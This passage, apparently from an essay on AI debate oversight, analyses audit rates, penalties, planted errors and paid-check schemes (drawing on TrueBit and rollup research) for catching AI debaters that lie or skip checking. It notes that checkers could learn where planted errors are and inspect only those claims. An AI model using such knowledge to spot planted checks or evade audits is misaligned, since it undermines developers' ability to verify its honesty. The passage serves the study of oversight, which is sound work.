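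Audits therefore need a more accurate judge than ordinary disputes do. If each audit used the 25-person majority vote described earlier, 149 audits would take 3,725 individual judgments. If the voters' mistakes were independent, the audits would have about a 5% chance of rejecting at least one true claim.

Audits can deter lying as well as measure it. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a proposal for an open market in AI computation, relies on random spot checks for this reason. In the checking game, a larger penalty failed to deter lying because the challenger responded by checking less, but the penalty works if the judge commits to a fixed audit rate. With a perfect judge, lying is unprofitable if the audit rate is above G/(G + L), which is 50% when L is 100 and 10% when L is 900. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, derives the same formula and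 points out that audits save little when cheating is very profitable. If the gain is 24 times the penalty, the audit rate must exceed 96%.

With 50 audits for 1,000 claims and a gain of 100, the penalty would have to be more than 1,900 if the judge is perfect and 3,200 if the judge is right 80% of the time. In the second case, an honest claimant would lose an average of 32 on every true claim because of wrong verdicts, and might prefer to say nothing. Audits also take time away from disputes. If challengers who are right already fill all 50 slots, using 10 of them for audits means the judge corrects 8 fewer known falsehoods.

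A penalty can't deter a mistake that both debaters believe. An audit may still find it, but only if the judge can recognize it.

### Planted errors and paid checks

TrueBit, the system that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for outsourcing computations, deals with the verifier's dilemma by planting errors. They argue that paying people for checking doesn't ensure that they check properly, and paying them for finding errors doesn't work if they expect to find none. So about once in a thousand tasks, TrueBit forces the person doing the work to submit a wrong answer, and whoever catches it wins a jackpot. The jackpot has to be at least a thousand times the cost of a check. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that verification would add 5 to 50 times the cost of the task.

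In the checking game, a challenger benefits from checking every claim if more than k/R of the claims contain planted errors. With k = 1 and R = 50, that threshold is 2%. The claimant would then have no reason to lie, because every claim would be checked. Landis warns that checkers might learn who plants the errors and inspect only those claims, and that somebody has to pay for the planted errors. A developer training AI debaters could insert errors anywhere and use reward points instead of money, but the errors would have to look like real ones.

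Planted errors also help a developer estimate how many false claims go unchallenged. Suppose challengers contest 90 of 100 planted falsehoods and correctly contest 45 real ones. If planted and real falsehoods are equally hard to find, there were about 50 real ones and challengers missed about 5. If the real ones were harder to find, this estimate is too low. Mistakes that the developer shares with the models are the hardest to plant, because the developer doesn't know they are mistakes.

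Mamageishvili and Felten instead propose paying checkers for proof that they checked. Each checker must respond on a small random share of claims, but it can find out whether a response is due only by working out the answer. A checker that stays silent when a response is due loses its deposit. If checking a claim costs 1 and a response is due on one claim in 50, a payment of just over 50 per response makes it worthwhile to check every claim. This restores a pure-strategy equilibrium in which everyone checks. The scheme works for computations, where every honest checker gets exactly the same answer, but not for questions such as whether a study has a serious flaw.

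Landis's suggestion to hide small rewards where only a careful search would find them may be easier to adapt for such questions. A developer could hide a marker in the study's appendix, though finding it would show that the debater had read the appendix but not that it had understood the study.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) requires several participants to each submit an answer, so none can stay silent, and a dispute begins if the answers differ. In AI debate, the developer could similarly ask the second debater for its own answer before showing it the first debater's claim. A debater that hadn't done the work would then have to guess, and a wrong guess would usually expose it. Two debaters with the same misconception would still give the same answer.
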